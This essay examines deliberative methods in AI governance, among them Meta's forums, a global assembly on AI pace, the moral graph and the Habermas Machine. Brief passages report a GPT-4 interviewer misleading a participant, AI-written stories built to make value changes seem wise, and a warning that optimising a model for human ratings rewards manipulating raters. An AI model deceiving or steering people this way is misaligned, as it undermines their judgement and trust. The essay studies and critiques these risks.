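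The 39 members who completed an exit survey reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before, a statistically significant change. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. The rating measures perceived legitimacy, and members who knew little about AI at the start could not easily notice what a lecture left out. In the earlier questionnaire, 57 per cent of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies and under 2 per cent for social media companies. Members were probably less wary of EPFL than they would have been of Meta.

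The published report doesn't compare the members with a control group, so it can't show whether the lectures, the discussions or the news that month made them more favourable. It describes the proposals as a "working basis" for further reflection. No parliament had requested the proposals or has to respond to them.

### Weak opinions and the people who write the briefing

Several results suggest that people's opinions about AI are weakly held. In Meta's forum, 24 per cent of American participants initially had no view on whether a chatbot with an entertaining personality should stick to its role. After deliberation, 13 per cent had no view. Support for the restriction rose by 16 points while opposition fell by 3, so much of the new support probably came from people who previously had no opinion. In Germany, the share who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or make things up,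 rose from 40 to 60 per cent. Chang and colleagues think participants were mostly learning something new rather than correcting false beliefs.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares how people's views on chatbots and on American politics change after a conversation. In the study, 4,088 Americans rated policy proposals before and after talking to a chatbot about them or, in the control group, about travel. The proposals about chatbots came from Meta's 2023 forum, and the political ones from deliberative polls. On average, individual ratings moved by 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals and 0.94 on the political ones. Yet in both cases about 44 per cent of people said the conversation had changed their views. Some of the extra movement may therefore be people giving inconsistent answers to questions they had never thought about, which is also a sign of weak opinions.

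Someone with a firm opinion on immigration can weigh a briefing against everything she has already heard. But if she has never wondered whether a chatbot should remember her, the briefing provides most of her facts and arguments, and the words for discussing them. Comparing her views before and after then shows little about whether the briefing steered her, because she had few views to begin with. Her final opinion may be sensible, but a different briefing could just as easily have led her to another sensible one.

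The people who know enough to write the briefing often have a stake in the subject, since they build AI, study it with grants or advise the companies. The most common safeguard is to have outsiders check the material. In the industry-wide forum, academics and civil society groups vetted the briefing, and some also served as expert panellists. One of these was the Collective Intelligence Project, which had also advised the group of companies, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. It had also worked with Anthropic on the public constitution. It may have done all these jobs well, but there are so few qualified groups that the same people can end up advising the sponsor, approving the briefing and answering questions about it.

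Vetting is better at catching false or slanted statements than missing questions. In Meta's forum, all three proposals about past conversations involved using them to offer "the best user experience", and differed in whether users would know and could delete them. None covered whether a company could use the conversations to sell advertising. A committee could approve every sentence in the briefing, and participants could still come away thinking that chatbot memory has only harmless uses.

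Participants can raise missing issues themselves, and a panel of experts who disagree should help them. This offers real protection when the subject is familiar. Members of the French climate convention, for example, already knew that a carbon tax might provoke street protests. But someone who has just learned what a language model is will find it harder to ask how companies make money from it, and the experts disagree only within the range that the organisers chose.

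Comparing participants with a control group can't show whether the briefing was biased, because a biased briefing would also change people's opinions. Publishing the data lets outsiders check the analysis, and Meta is supporting a group of independent researchers to do this. But they can't tell from the data what participants would have thought after reading a different briefing.

Hewitt and colleagues' experiment offers indirect evidence that the shifts in Meta's forum were probably not just a product of how Meta presented the issues. On average, the chatbots moved people's opinions in the same direction as the forum had, without its briefing, moderators or experts, while people who chatted about travel showed no such pattern. But the chatbots came from six AI developers, including Meta, and may share some of the industry's assumptions, so a trade union or a privacy campaign would have been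 a more independent source.

Participants in these deliberations have also tended to become more favourable to AI. In Meta's 2023 forum, the share who thought AI has a positive impact rose by between 4 and 9 points in all four countries. Members of the Swiss assembly became more favourable too. Stanford University's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants in the 2024 forum used AI tools more after deliberating. People may fear a technology less once they understand it, or they may warm to AI because people who work on it have spent a weekend explaining it to them. Participants in Meta's forum also became more hostile to the secret use of their data, so they weren't just accepting a favourable account of AI, but the evidence so far can't rule out either explanation.

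A better test would use two briefings, one written by developers and the other by their critics. Each side would choose its own proposals and experts, as well as a few shared questions, and the organisers would randomly assign discussion groups to one briefing or the other. Meta's forum had between 336 and 414 participants in each country, enough to detect a gap like the 20 points between the town's two briefings. If both halves answered the shared questions alike, the result would deserve much more weight. If their answers differed, the organisers could publish both and say that the public's view depends on who informs it. Somebody would still have to choose the two teams, so the regress would remain, but readers would know how much the choice of briefing mattered.

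In November 2025, Meta put a version of the regress directly to participants when it asked 550 people in India and the United States who should decide the rules for wearable technology. That is a good question, but these answers, too, came from people who had just read a briefing.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

The most ambitious proposal would give an assembly a say in how fast companies develop AI. The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, make the case for it in their essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026). In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both said the industry needed to pace itself. Landemore and Tang argue that the companies can't simply agree to slow down, because the American and Chinese governments each fear that the other would take the lead.

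Landemore and Tang think this race is closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma many people describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, a game based on a story by Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the others go hungry. They all prefer a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts that the rest will stay.

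Suppose, for illustration, that two countries each get a payoff of 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A country that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* can expect 4*p* from slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing. Slowing down is better if *p* is above two-thirds, so anything that makes the countries trust each other enough could end the race. But if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better at every value of *p*, so trust doesn't help.

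Landemore and Tang want to create that trust through verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators inspect their systems. Landemore and Tang object that these evaluators can't reassure a rival government if the labs engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the labs and national governments.

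One objection is that the game may not be a stag hunt. Landemore and Tang assume that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone. A government that considers the danger small, or expects its lead to last, would disagree, and a trustworthy witness would not change its calculation. An assembly might still change the government's view of the danger, but it would then be acting as a persuader rather than a witness, and governments often ignore persuaders.

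It is also unclear why a government would believe the assembly. Its members could not inspect an AI system, so they would depend on technical experts, many of whom have worked for the labs. The difficulty with briefings would return, with far more at stake. The American and Chinese governments would each want to know who chose the experts, who was paying, and whether members from the other country could speak freely.

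Lafont's objection to giving mini-publics binding power would be harder to answer for a global assembly than for Ireland's, because no world electorate could vote on its conclusions. The governments could reject them, but probably for strategic reasons that had little to do with the quality of the argument. Landemore and Tang can fairly reply that a few executives and officials now decide how fast AI is developed, and that most of the people who bear the risk have no say over them either. That reply strongly supports consulting a global assembly, but it gives much weaker support for making the assembly's conclusions binding.

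A more modest case for assemblies on AI is that they can work through the details of particular proposals, as the Swiss members did. Frazier (2026), introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that public demand for regulation has surged, but that polls give only broad indications of how people would judge such proposals. With opinions this weak, however, an assembly's conclusions are best treated as material for a wider public to examine, which is easier to arrange within one country. If Ireland or the United Kingdom held a national assembly on AI, parliament could set the question, a committee could cross-examine the experts, and voters could punish a government that adopted bad advice, though none of them could make a company in California or a laboratory in Beijing slow down.

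## The moral graph: asking people which changes of value are gains

The deliberative polls on AI recorded how people's opinions changed, but nobody asked the participants whether the changes were improvements. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) present Moral Graph Elicitation, a method for asking people that question. They developed it at the Meaning Alignment Institute, one of ten teams that OpenAI funded to design democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program*, 2024).

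### From an answer to a values card

Each participant starts with a difficult request that someone might send to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. The participant says what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, and a separate chatbot, running on GPT-4, interviews them about their answer.

The interview is designed to identify values in a narrow sense, meaning criteria that people use when they choose and that matter to them for their own sake. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it reflects something she cherishes.

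Participants often begin with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot then asks what good thing the rule protects, when they have lived by it, or whom they admire for living by it. It uses the answers to write a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. Participants can ask for changes.

The list makes the card more specific than a principle such as "be honest". One honest person checks how strong the evidence for her claim is, another considers how the listener might misunderstand him, and a third notices whether the words feel true to her. These would be three different cards. If two cards would direct people's attention to the same things, the system merges them.

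The paper prints one interview in full. A woman wrote that abortion is murder and that the baby has a soul. When the chatbot asked about her own experience, she said she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, but had since matured in her faith. The chatbot gave her a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that helping a Muslim or a Buddhist do so would violate her faith. The chatbot replied that the card would only guide ChatGPT's conversations with her. This was misleading, because the Meaning Alignment Institute wanted a single model for everyone, as it explains in its first report on the trial, *OpenAI x DFT*. She accepted the card, but only for fellow Christians.

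The card left out her claim that the baby has a soul. A slogan can sometimes hide a value that both sides share, so Klingefjord and colleagues think many conflicts of value are illusory. But their prompt for scoring how ideological an answer is treats strong judgements about other people's lives as a sign of ideology, so it can misclassify a sincere moral conviction as a slogan. The interview also shifts the question from what ChatGPT should say to what it should attend to, and this shift produces some of the agreement that the method finds.

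### Judging whether someone became wiser

GPT-4 then looks for pairs of cards in which one value might improve on the other. It works out what both values are really about and what the second makes clearer, and writes a story to show this. In one story for the context of motivation, the narrator relied on discipline and routine but felt exhausted and uninspired. After a conversation about astronomy led to hours of happy research, the narrator realised that curiosity could lead to achievement without force.

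Participants read three such stories and say whether the person in each became wiser, answering yes, no or not sure. They don't have to say which value they like more.

Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if people who have learned to choose by it no longer need the other. They draw on two philosophers to explain how this can happen. One is Charles Taylor, from whom they take the idea of an "epistemic gain", in which a new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. For example, a father might insist on discipline because he wants his son to achieve something, and then realise that curiosity would help the boy achieve it more reliably.

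The moral graph draws on Ruth Chang's idea of a "more comprehensive value", which shows how to balance two conflicting values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone torn between honesty and tact. She may come to value respect for the person she is talking to, which helps her see when honesty should come first and when tact should.

In both cases, people can recognise an improvement without agreeing on an ultimate moral principle, just as they can tell that a map is better once a misplaced bridge on it has been corrected. Some changes are not improvements in this sense. A parent who stops focusing on curiosity and starts focusing on a healthy family life has decided that something else matters. Klingefjord and colleagues call this a "shift in focus", because neither value corrects the other.

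If a majority thinks the person in the story became wiser, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph. The institute's first report describes stricter rules, under which an arrow also fails if a substantial minority would reverse it or if the answers are too scattered. Only 2 of 71 candidate arrows failed because people disagreed about the direction. The 2024 paper reports a final graph of 85 values and 100 arrows, so it evidently uses a different counting method. About 500 people judged three stories each, so an arrow can have had at most about 15 votes on average.

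### Four values worked by hand

Suppose a parent asks ChatGPT how to get a ten-year-old to do his homework, and participants propose four values: discipline, rewards, curiosity and understanding (finding out why the boy avoids the work). Participants agree that moving from either discipline or rewards to curiosity is a gain, and that moving from curiosity to understanding is also a gain.

The researchers pick the winning value with PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages. A page ranks highly if highly ranked pages link to it. Similarly, a value ranks highly here if it improves on values that rank highly themselves. In a simple version, every value gets 0.15 to start with, plus 85 per cent of the score of each value it improves on. (A value with several arrows leading out of it would divide its score among them.)

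| Value | Improves on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline | – | 0.15 |
| Rewards | – | 0.15 |
| Curiosity | Discipline, rewards | 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.405 |
| Understanding | Curiosity | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.405 ≈ 0.494 |

A simple count would rank curiosity above understanding, because two arrows point to curiosity and only one points to understanding. PageRank ranks understanding higher because its one arrow comes from curiosity.

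The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* defends passing votes along in this way. Suppose Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Alice has in effect said that Betty is wise here, so it seems reasonable to count Alice as supporting Carla's value too. But Alice might think Carla's value is foolish. Counting her vote for it assumes that she defers to Betty on a question nobody asked her, which is close to the blind deference that Lafont criticised. The institute admits there may be a trade-off between democratic legitimacy and wisdom, and suggests an adjustable limit on how far votes can be passed along.

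The result also depends on which stories GPT-4 writes. If it had never written a story about the move from curiosity to understanding, understanding would have scored 0.15 and curiosity would have won, even though nobody had voted against understanding.

### The trial

The researchers recruited 500 people through Prolific, an online service, to match the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three requests: the question about abortion, the one about homework, or a third about what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The process took about 15 minutes, and 97 per cent of participants ended up with a values card.

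In the survey afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented, 70.3 per cent said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2 per cent said they had gained respect for the other participants. The researchers also ran two Polis consultations modelled on Anthropic's, with 300 people in each, and the moral graph did better on every question they considered relevant to legitimacy. These results measure perceived legitimacy, and they may be due more to the interview than to the graph, since only the moral graph method had a chatbot interview each person individually about their life.

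The researchers put a more demanding question to participants whose value had ranked below another. They showed them their value between two neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and asked whether its position was fair. Eighty-nine per cent said it was.

The researchers have described this figure in different ways. An appendix to the paper says that in 89 per cent of cases, people with a losing value endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. That would be much more impressive than agreement that the outcome was fair, because people can accept that an election was fair and still prefer the candidate who lost. In either version, participants knew which value other people had judged wiser, and some may have gone along with them. Hiding the votes from half the participants would have shown how many did.

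Klingefjord and colleagues also found that participants were as likely to choose cards written for a different request as cards written for their own (38.3 and 38.2 per cent of the time). They take this as evidence that values carry over to new situations. But if a card written for a question about abortion seems just as suitable for one about weapons, it may be less specific than its designers hoped.

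The researchers also conclude that the graph can find expertise without anyone naming the experts beforehand. Their evidence comes from 60 conversations about the abortion request in which participants mentioned that they had had or considered an abortion. The most common card in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22 per cent of them. As more people took part, the card's rank rose under PageRank and fell slightly in a count of direct votes.

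This result is promising, but it concerns a single value, and most people with the same experience ended up with a different card. The woman who objected to "Religious Adherence" seems to have had relevant experience too. Her card lost to "Faith-anchored personal growth", which stresses a person's own relationship with her faith and conscience.

### An answer to Thomas's two doctors

The moral graph addresses the circularity more directly than the other AI methods because participants judge whether a change in values is a gain. Polis and Meta's forums did not have participants judge whether a change of opinion was an improvement, so they could not use those judgements to separate learning from steering.

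Thomas, the patient who agreed with whichever doctor he saw, could not settle which advice was better. Suppose people read about one patient who came to accept the operation and another who came to refuse it, along with each patient's reasons. If readers saw the first change as a gain and the second as a loss, they would have some basis for choosing between the two. The moral graph is an attempt to provide the criterion that Sugden found missing.

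Someone who has changed his life because of a new value has a strong motive to believe that the change was wise. It therefore helps that the judges are strangers reading about the change, who have no such motive.

### The satisfied victim

A person who has been manipulated successfully also endorses the change. Suppose a man used to think for himself but now, after a year in a sect, trusts his teacher. He says he always wanted the truth and that trusting his teacher gets him there with less confusion. His account has the same form as the story about discipline and curiosity, since he has kept his underlying aim and found what he considers a better way to pursue it. People with adaptive preferences can also sincerely describe wanting less as having grown wiser.

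Strangers might doubt the sect member's account if they learned that the sect had cut him off from his friends and deprived him of sleep. But the example story in the paper contains only the narrator's experiences and reasons, both invented by GPT-4. A story about the sect member in that style could easily leave out the lost sleep.

One could reply that the graph ranks values, not the ways people acquired them. A value someone picked up through manipulation might still be good, and readers can assess the reasons for themselves. This reply is fair as long as nobody is manipulating the readers.

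The institute's replies mostly concern who could tamper with the graph. It argues that a marketing slogan is unlikely to get in, because the interviewer keeps asking people what they care about underneath. An AI company would also find it hard to change the graph secretly if outsiders could inspect it and trace each value back to the conversations it came from. These safeguards protect against outside campaigns and dishonest companies, but they offer less protection against an interviewer that attributes to people things they didn't mean.

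Klingefjord and colleagues also report that people whose first answers were the most ideological felt just as well represented by their cards as everyone else did. But a chatbot that talked people out of their convictions and left them pleased with the result would produce the same survey answers.

### Who writes the stories

Judging curiosity wiser than discipline is itself a preference, because it ranks the options, and participants form it during the procedure, after reading a story. The circularity therefore also affects judgements about wisdom. Asking people which of those judgements are wise would not remove it, because their answers would be preferences too.

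Klingefjord and colleagues answer that moral learning needs no final level, because people can justify each step by comparing it with the one before. This is a good answer to a sceptic who wants a proof from first principles. But it supports the moral graph only if participants judged each step on its merits, which is doubtful because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the changes in the stories "seem like plausible gains in wisdom". GPT-4 also conducted the interviews, wrote the cards and selected the pairs to compare.

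The final graph contained only one small cycle, a loop in which each value is supposedly wiser than the last. The institute sees the lack of conflict as evidence that people agree about values more than they think. The lack of conflict might also arise because a single model with a consistent outlook wrote all the stories.

One could easily write a story that goes the other way. A man follows his curiosity from one hobby to the next and gives each up once it gets difficult. Then he joins an orchestra and practises scales even on days when he would rather not. After a year he enjoys music more than he enjoyed any of those hobbies, and he realises that he had been missing discipline. Many readers would say that he had become wiser too.

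The researchers could therefore write equally persuasive stories in both directions for each pair of values, and show each participant one of the two at random. If most people approved the move from discipline to curiosity and rejected the reverse, the arrow would reflect something about the values. If they approved whichever story they read, the storyteller would be deciding the result, much as the organisers did by choosing the town's briefing. The arrow from discipline to curiosity might fail this test, but some arrows would surely survive it. Edelman and colleagues mention the move from accepting slavery to rejecting it, and few readers today would think the reverse wise, however well someone told the story.

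Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest using real accounts from users' conversations instead. This would limit how much GPT-4 could invent, but some accounts would come from people like the sect member, and somebody would still have to select them. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement, *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, asked whether the team had data on how the results changed when they varied the process. The commenter also warned that heavily optimising a model to earn high human ratings on these values would give it an incentive to manipulate its raters.

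The Meaning Alignment Institute hopes that a far more capable AI could one day extend the graph, with humans checking its work. It sets three conditions for this. The AI's moral reasoning must be "hard to counterfeit", so that it can't make an arbitrary change seem good. People must be able to check the reasoning, and a series of sound steps must not lead to a bizarre conclusion. The first condition already matters for GPT-4, but the trial did not test whether GPT-4's stories met it.

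### Full-Stack Alignment

In December 2025 the three researchers, joined by a much larger group, extended the idea from chatbots to companies, markets and governments. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which limit what can count as a value without prescribing which values people should hold, much as grammar limits what counts as a sentence. The values card is one of their main examples.

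They argue that a plain ranking of preferences leaves out too much. If someone puts her career before her relationships, the ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. Written principles have a different weakness, because an AI system may take its own suggestions as proof of what the user values. A satisfied user may have been well understood or subtly manipulated, "with no clear way to tell the difference". This is a good criticism, but it also applies to the interviews behind the moral graph, in which GPT-4 drafted the cards and participants approved them.

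Edelman and colleagues want models of value to distinguish changes that people would endorse "upon reflection and with further deliberation" from changes caused by pressure or manipulation. Asking people after further deliberation is better than asking them straight away. If the sect member spent a month with his old friends, he might take a different view of his teacher. But someone would have to decide whom he should talk to and for how long, and the sect would propose its own answers. The paper lists as an open question how to tell genuine moral help from subtle manipulation when an AI helps someone think through a decision. They have set the distinction as a requirement for future systems but don't yet have a test for it.

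It is also unclear how well a model trained on a moral graph would behave. The 2024 paper left training for later, and in *Wise AI* Klingefjord describes a $5,550 grant towards fine-tuning an open-source model. The institute expects satisfaction to fall once a graph has consequences that some people dislike.

The trial produced no decision that outsiders could reject, although the institute published the graph for anyone to explore. A further test could show a new group of people each pair of cards without a story, along with the best arguments each value's supporters could write, and ask which value, if either, improved on the other. If the new group agreed with the direction of most of the graph's arrows, the case that the graph records wisdom would no longer depend on the stories GPT-4 wrote.

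## The Habermas Machine and AI delegates

In the moral graph trial, GPT-4 wrote the stories that participants used to judge one another's values. Google DeepMind has built the Habermas Machine, in which language models write the group's conclusion as well. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on it with 5,734 people in the UK. In newer systems, AI models deliberate on behalf of absent people, and some researchers have simulated whole assemblies. A decision made this way might rest on a model's predictions that people would change their minds, even though nobody actually did.

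### How the machine writes a group's statement

The machine works like a mediator who meets each party privately before proposing something they might all accept. Groups usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 possible group statements.
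3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16, based on what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each member privately criticises it. The machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the members rank those too.
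7. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The developers trained the first model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on how those participants had ranked statements.

Suppose five residents of the town write about the main street, and the machine drafts three statements. "Close" would shut the street to cars for safety. "Trial" would shut it at weekends for a year and compensate shops that lose trade. "Open" would keep the cars and add crossings. The second model predicts these rankings:

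| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | Close | Trial | Open |
| Ed | Close | Trial | Open |
| Farah | Trial | Open | Close |
| Gus | Open | Trial | Close |
| Hana | Open | Trial | Close |

Only Farah puts Trial first, but Farah, Gus and Hana prefer it to Close, and Dina, Ed and Farah prefer it to Open, so it beats each by three votes to two and wins. The machine uses the Schulze method, which always picks the option that beats every other one head to head, if one exists. If there is a majority cycle, the method compares chains of victories and treats each chain as only as strong as its narrowest victory. It also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which matters when one model has written them all.

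In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) call a table of each person's ratings of each statement a "will matrix". Polis builds this table from people's votes, whereas the Habermas Machine infers it. If the model is wrong about Farah and she actually prefers Open to Trial, Open would beat both of the other statements. The residents' vote can correct this mistake only if Open is among the statements they see. The two models therefore determine which statements the residents can vote on, and nobody in the group knows which ones were left out.

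### The machine against human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 six-person groups and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group liked best. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time. That is a modest lead over amateurs, and professional mediators might have done better.

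The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105. Length affected ratings, but members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for it. A separate group of 155 readers found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. The paper's summary says these readers also rated the machine higher for "perceived fairness", but the detailed results show no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

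In three further sets of groups without a human mediator, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have liked it better because they had worked on it. The researchers therefore had 245 new participants write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, one of which ignored the critiques. Participants gave higher rankings to statements from the version that used their critiques, so the content of the critiques had made a difference.

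### Division within groups

Participants rated their position on each question before and after the session. The researchers measured a group's agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's. A group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60, and an even split scores 0.

Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides can turn a 3–2 split into a 4–1 split and raise the agreement score from 20 to 60, so an 8-point rise is equivalent to one such change in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

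Another 75 groups read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their average agreement did not change. The comparison suggests that the machine did more than pass on other people's views. But these groups also wrote no critiques, and writing one may itself have made people reconsider.

Another result suggests that critiques weren't essential. In the experiment with human mediators, which also had no critiques, members' views converged in rounds where they preferred the human's statement to the machine's. The researchers conclude that mediation itself may bring people together, whoever does it. This analysis was exploratory, so the result is only suggestive.

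### The majority and the minority

About 77 per cent of the discussions in the three main sets of groups began with some disagreement. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent, so opinion moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

To measure how much weight the statements gave each side, Tessler and colleagues used a language model to turn every text into a list of numbers, then placed each text on a line between "agree" and "disagree". The minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average. Its opinions had a proportionate weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The weight probably rose because the minority objected to first drafts that leaned towards the majority, and the machine then revised them towards the minority's view.

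The wording therefore moved towards the minority while people moved, on balance, towards the majority. Both can happen, because a statement can acknowledge a minority's concerns and still persuade its members to give up their position. They may have given it up because the majority had taken their objections seriously, which is how deliberation should work. Or a courteous sentence about their concerns may have made it easier to go along with everyone else. The measure can't be used to tell which happened, because it shows only which way a text leans, not whether it answers anyone's argument.

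### A virtual assembly

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. For a more representative test, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, without hearing from experts.

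Agreement within groups rose much as it had before, and on five questions the groups tended to shift in the same direction:

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

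The evidence was weaker for the last three, and views on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no control group for these nine questions. But a simple left or right slant in the machine would not easily explain why participants became more favourable to both asylum seekers and national pride.

The asylum result is also evidence against mere conformity. If people had only been joining the larger side, support, which started at 39 per cent, should have fallen in most groups. Instead it rose to a narrow majority.

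### Persuasive reasons or persuasive wording

Shifts in the same direction across many groups suggest the influence of shared arguments more than pressure from each group's majority. But the same machine wrote all these groups' statements, so it could also have steered them. The researchers tested whether groups moved further when more of their statements leaned to one side, and found no significant relationship in either the assembly or the earlier experiments. This is some evidence against steering, but the test could have missed a real effect because its measure of leaning is rough, accounting for only about 41 per cent of the variation in how participants rated their own positions.

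If reasons caused the convergence, it is harder to explain why groups that read each other's opinions in the original words did not converge. Participants who used the machine converged after seeing only the reasons a model had selected and rephrased. Reasons could still explain the difference, since a good summary can make an argument easier to follow. People may also have changed their minds after reading the raw opinions, but in different directions, which would leave average agreement the same. Still, the comparison doesn't rule out that people were moved by the phrasing, or by learning that the group had a position.

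Working in private removes only part of the social pressure. Members don't have to disagree with a neighbour face to face, but they can still learn where the group stands from a statement written as "we believe". That knowledge is enough for the social comparison that Sunstein used to explain the Colorado results.

Another possibility is that the machine helped many participants by putting their views into better words than their own, without changing those views. In 60 per cent of discussions, participants said their view had not changed, yet in two-thirds they chose the group's final statement over their own opinion as the best expression of what they now thought.

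A stronger test would vary the reasons and the wording separately. Some groups would get a polished statement of a position with no reasons, and others would get the same position with the members' reasons in plain, even clumsy, prose. A third set would get an equally polished statement of the minority's position. This matters because the machine's training does not favour reasons over phrasing, and either can raise the score that participants give a statement.

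### Agreement as a target

The developers named the machine after Habermas because, in their summary, he proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Several critics think this misuses his ideas. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but worries about the kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. As Zaghouani (2026) summarises the argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Habermas treats consensus as a precondition of the right kind of discourse, rather than something people should organise deliberation to achieve.

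If the shopkeeper won her neighbour over with a phrase he happened to like, she would have his support without having justified anything. The machine looks for the statement that will win the most support and doesn't separately test whether that statement is justified. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't check facts and may produce an ill-informed statement from ill-informed opinions. If all five residents had read the briefing with the misplaced decimal point, the statement of their common ground could well include the false figure.

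Palomo Hernández makes the same complaint about agreement in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, and adds that the machine confines people to a private exchange with a computer and reduces their part in politics to supplying opinions and rating texts. Under Habermas's second rule, anyone may question any claim. With the machine, members can question the group's statement, but they can't ask Gus why he thinks crossings would be enough, and the machine determines how their questions are answered.

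He also objects that an AI system set the agenda. A language model wrote 10,000 candidate questions from 175 examples, and the researchers then removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. This would be a serious fault in a public consultation, but less so in an experiment that needed thousands of questions and decided nothing. A council using the machine could set its own question, and people could hold the council responsible for that choice.

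The developers have since made a fuller case in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), which starts from what Fishkin calls a trilemma among participation, equality and deliberation. Mass voting includes everyone and counts them equally but involves little deliberation. Online forums let many people talk, but organised groups can dominate them. Deliberative polls provide equality and deliberation but can't include many people. A machine that reads every opinion might ease the conflict between these aims.

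They also define common ground more modestly than their critics do, as what people are willing to accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it. It could be a list of points on which the group still disagrees. They don't intend the system to produce binding policy on its own, and say people should remain free to criticise, revise or reject what it proposes.

This answers much of the criticism. A clear account of a disagreement would help the town, and producing one doesn't require anyone to change their mind. But the machine in the experiments had the narrower task of producing statements people would endorse, and Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed more to this than any other part of the system. A machine that chose statements for how accurately they described the disagreement would need different training, and the 56 per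 cent result would not show how well that machine worked.

For larger groups, the developers suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage, which is an advantage over a single summary of a thousand opinions. But if 200 residents shared an unpopular view and were spread evenly, there would be only two of them at each table. They could object at the first stage, but nobody would represent them at the second. The machine would have to be designed to carry their dissent into the later stages.

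Zaghouani proposes safeguards that would help with this. Each draft would include a line naming unresolved conflicts of value. Participants could trace a clause to the opinions behind it and challenge it if it misrepresented them. People would also have to ratify the result and could veto it. He offers this as a blueprint for others to test.

### Whether people accept AI-run deliberation

People who used the machine generally liked it. According to the developers' 2026 paper, most of the time they felt they had influenced the outcome, and they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Gelauff and others, in which people rated discussions on Stanford's automated platform as highly as discussions with human moderators on several measures. That software mainly manages the conversation and makes sure everyone can speak, which is easier to accept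 than a computer writing the group's position.

These ratings come from people who had agreed to take part, and the researchers had told them that an algorithm wrote the statements. Others may be less willing to take part, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, write of an "AI penalty" and a "new deliberative divide". If people who distrust AI stay away, participants will seem satisfied partly because those likely to be least satisfied are missing. A council would also miss their views on the main street, which may be unrelated to their views on AI.

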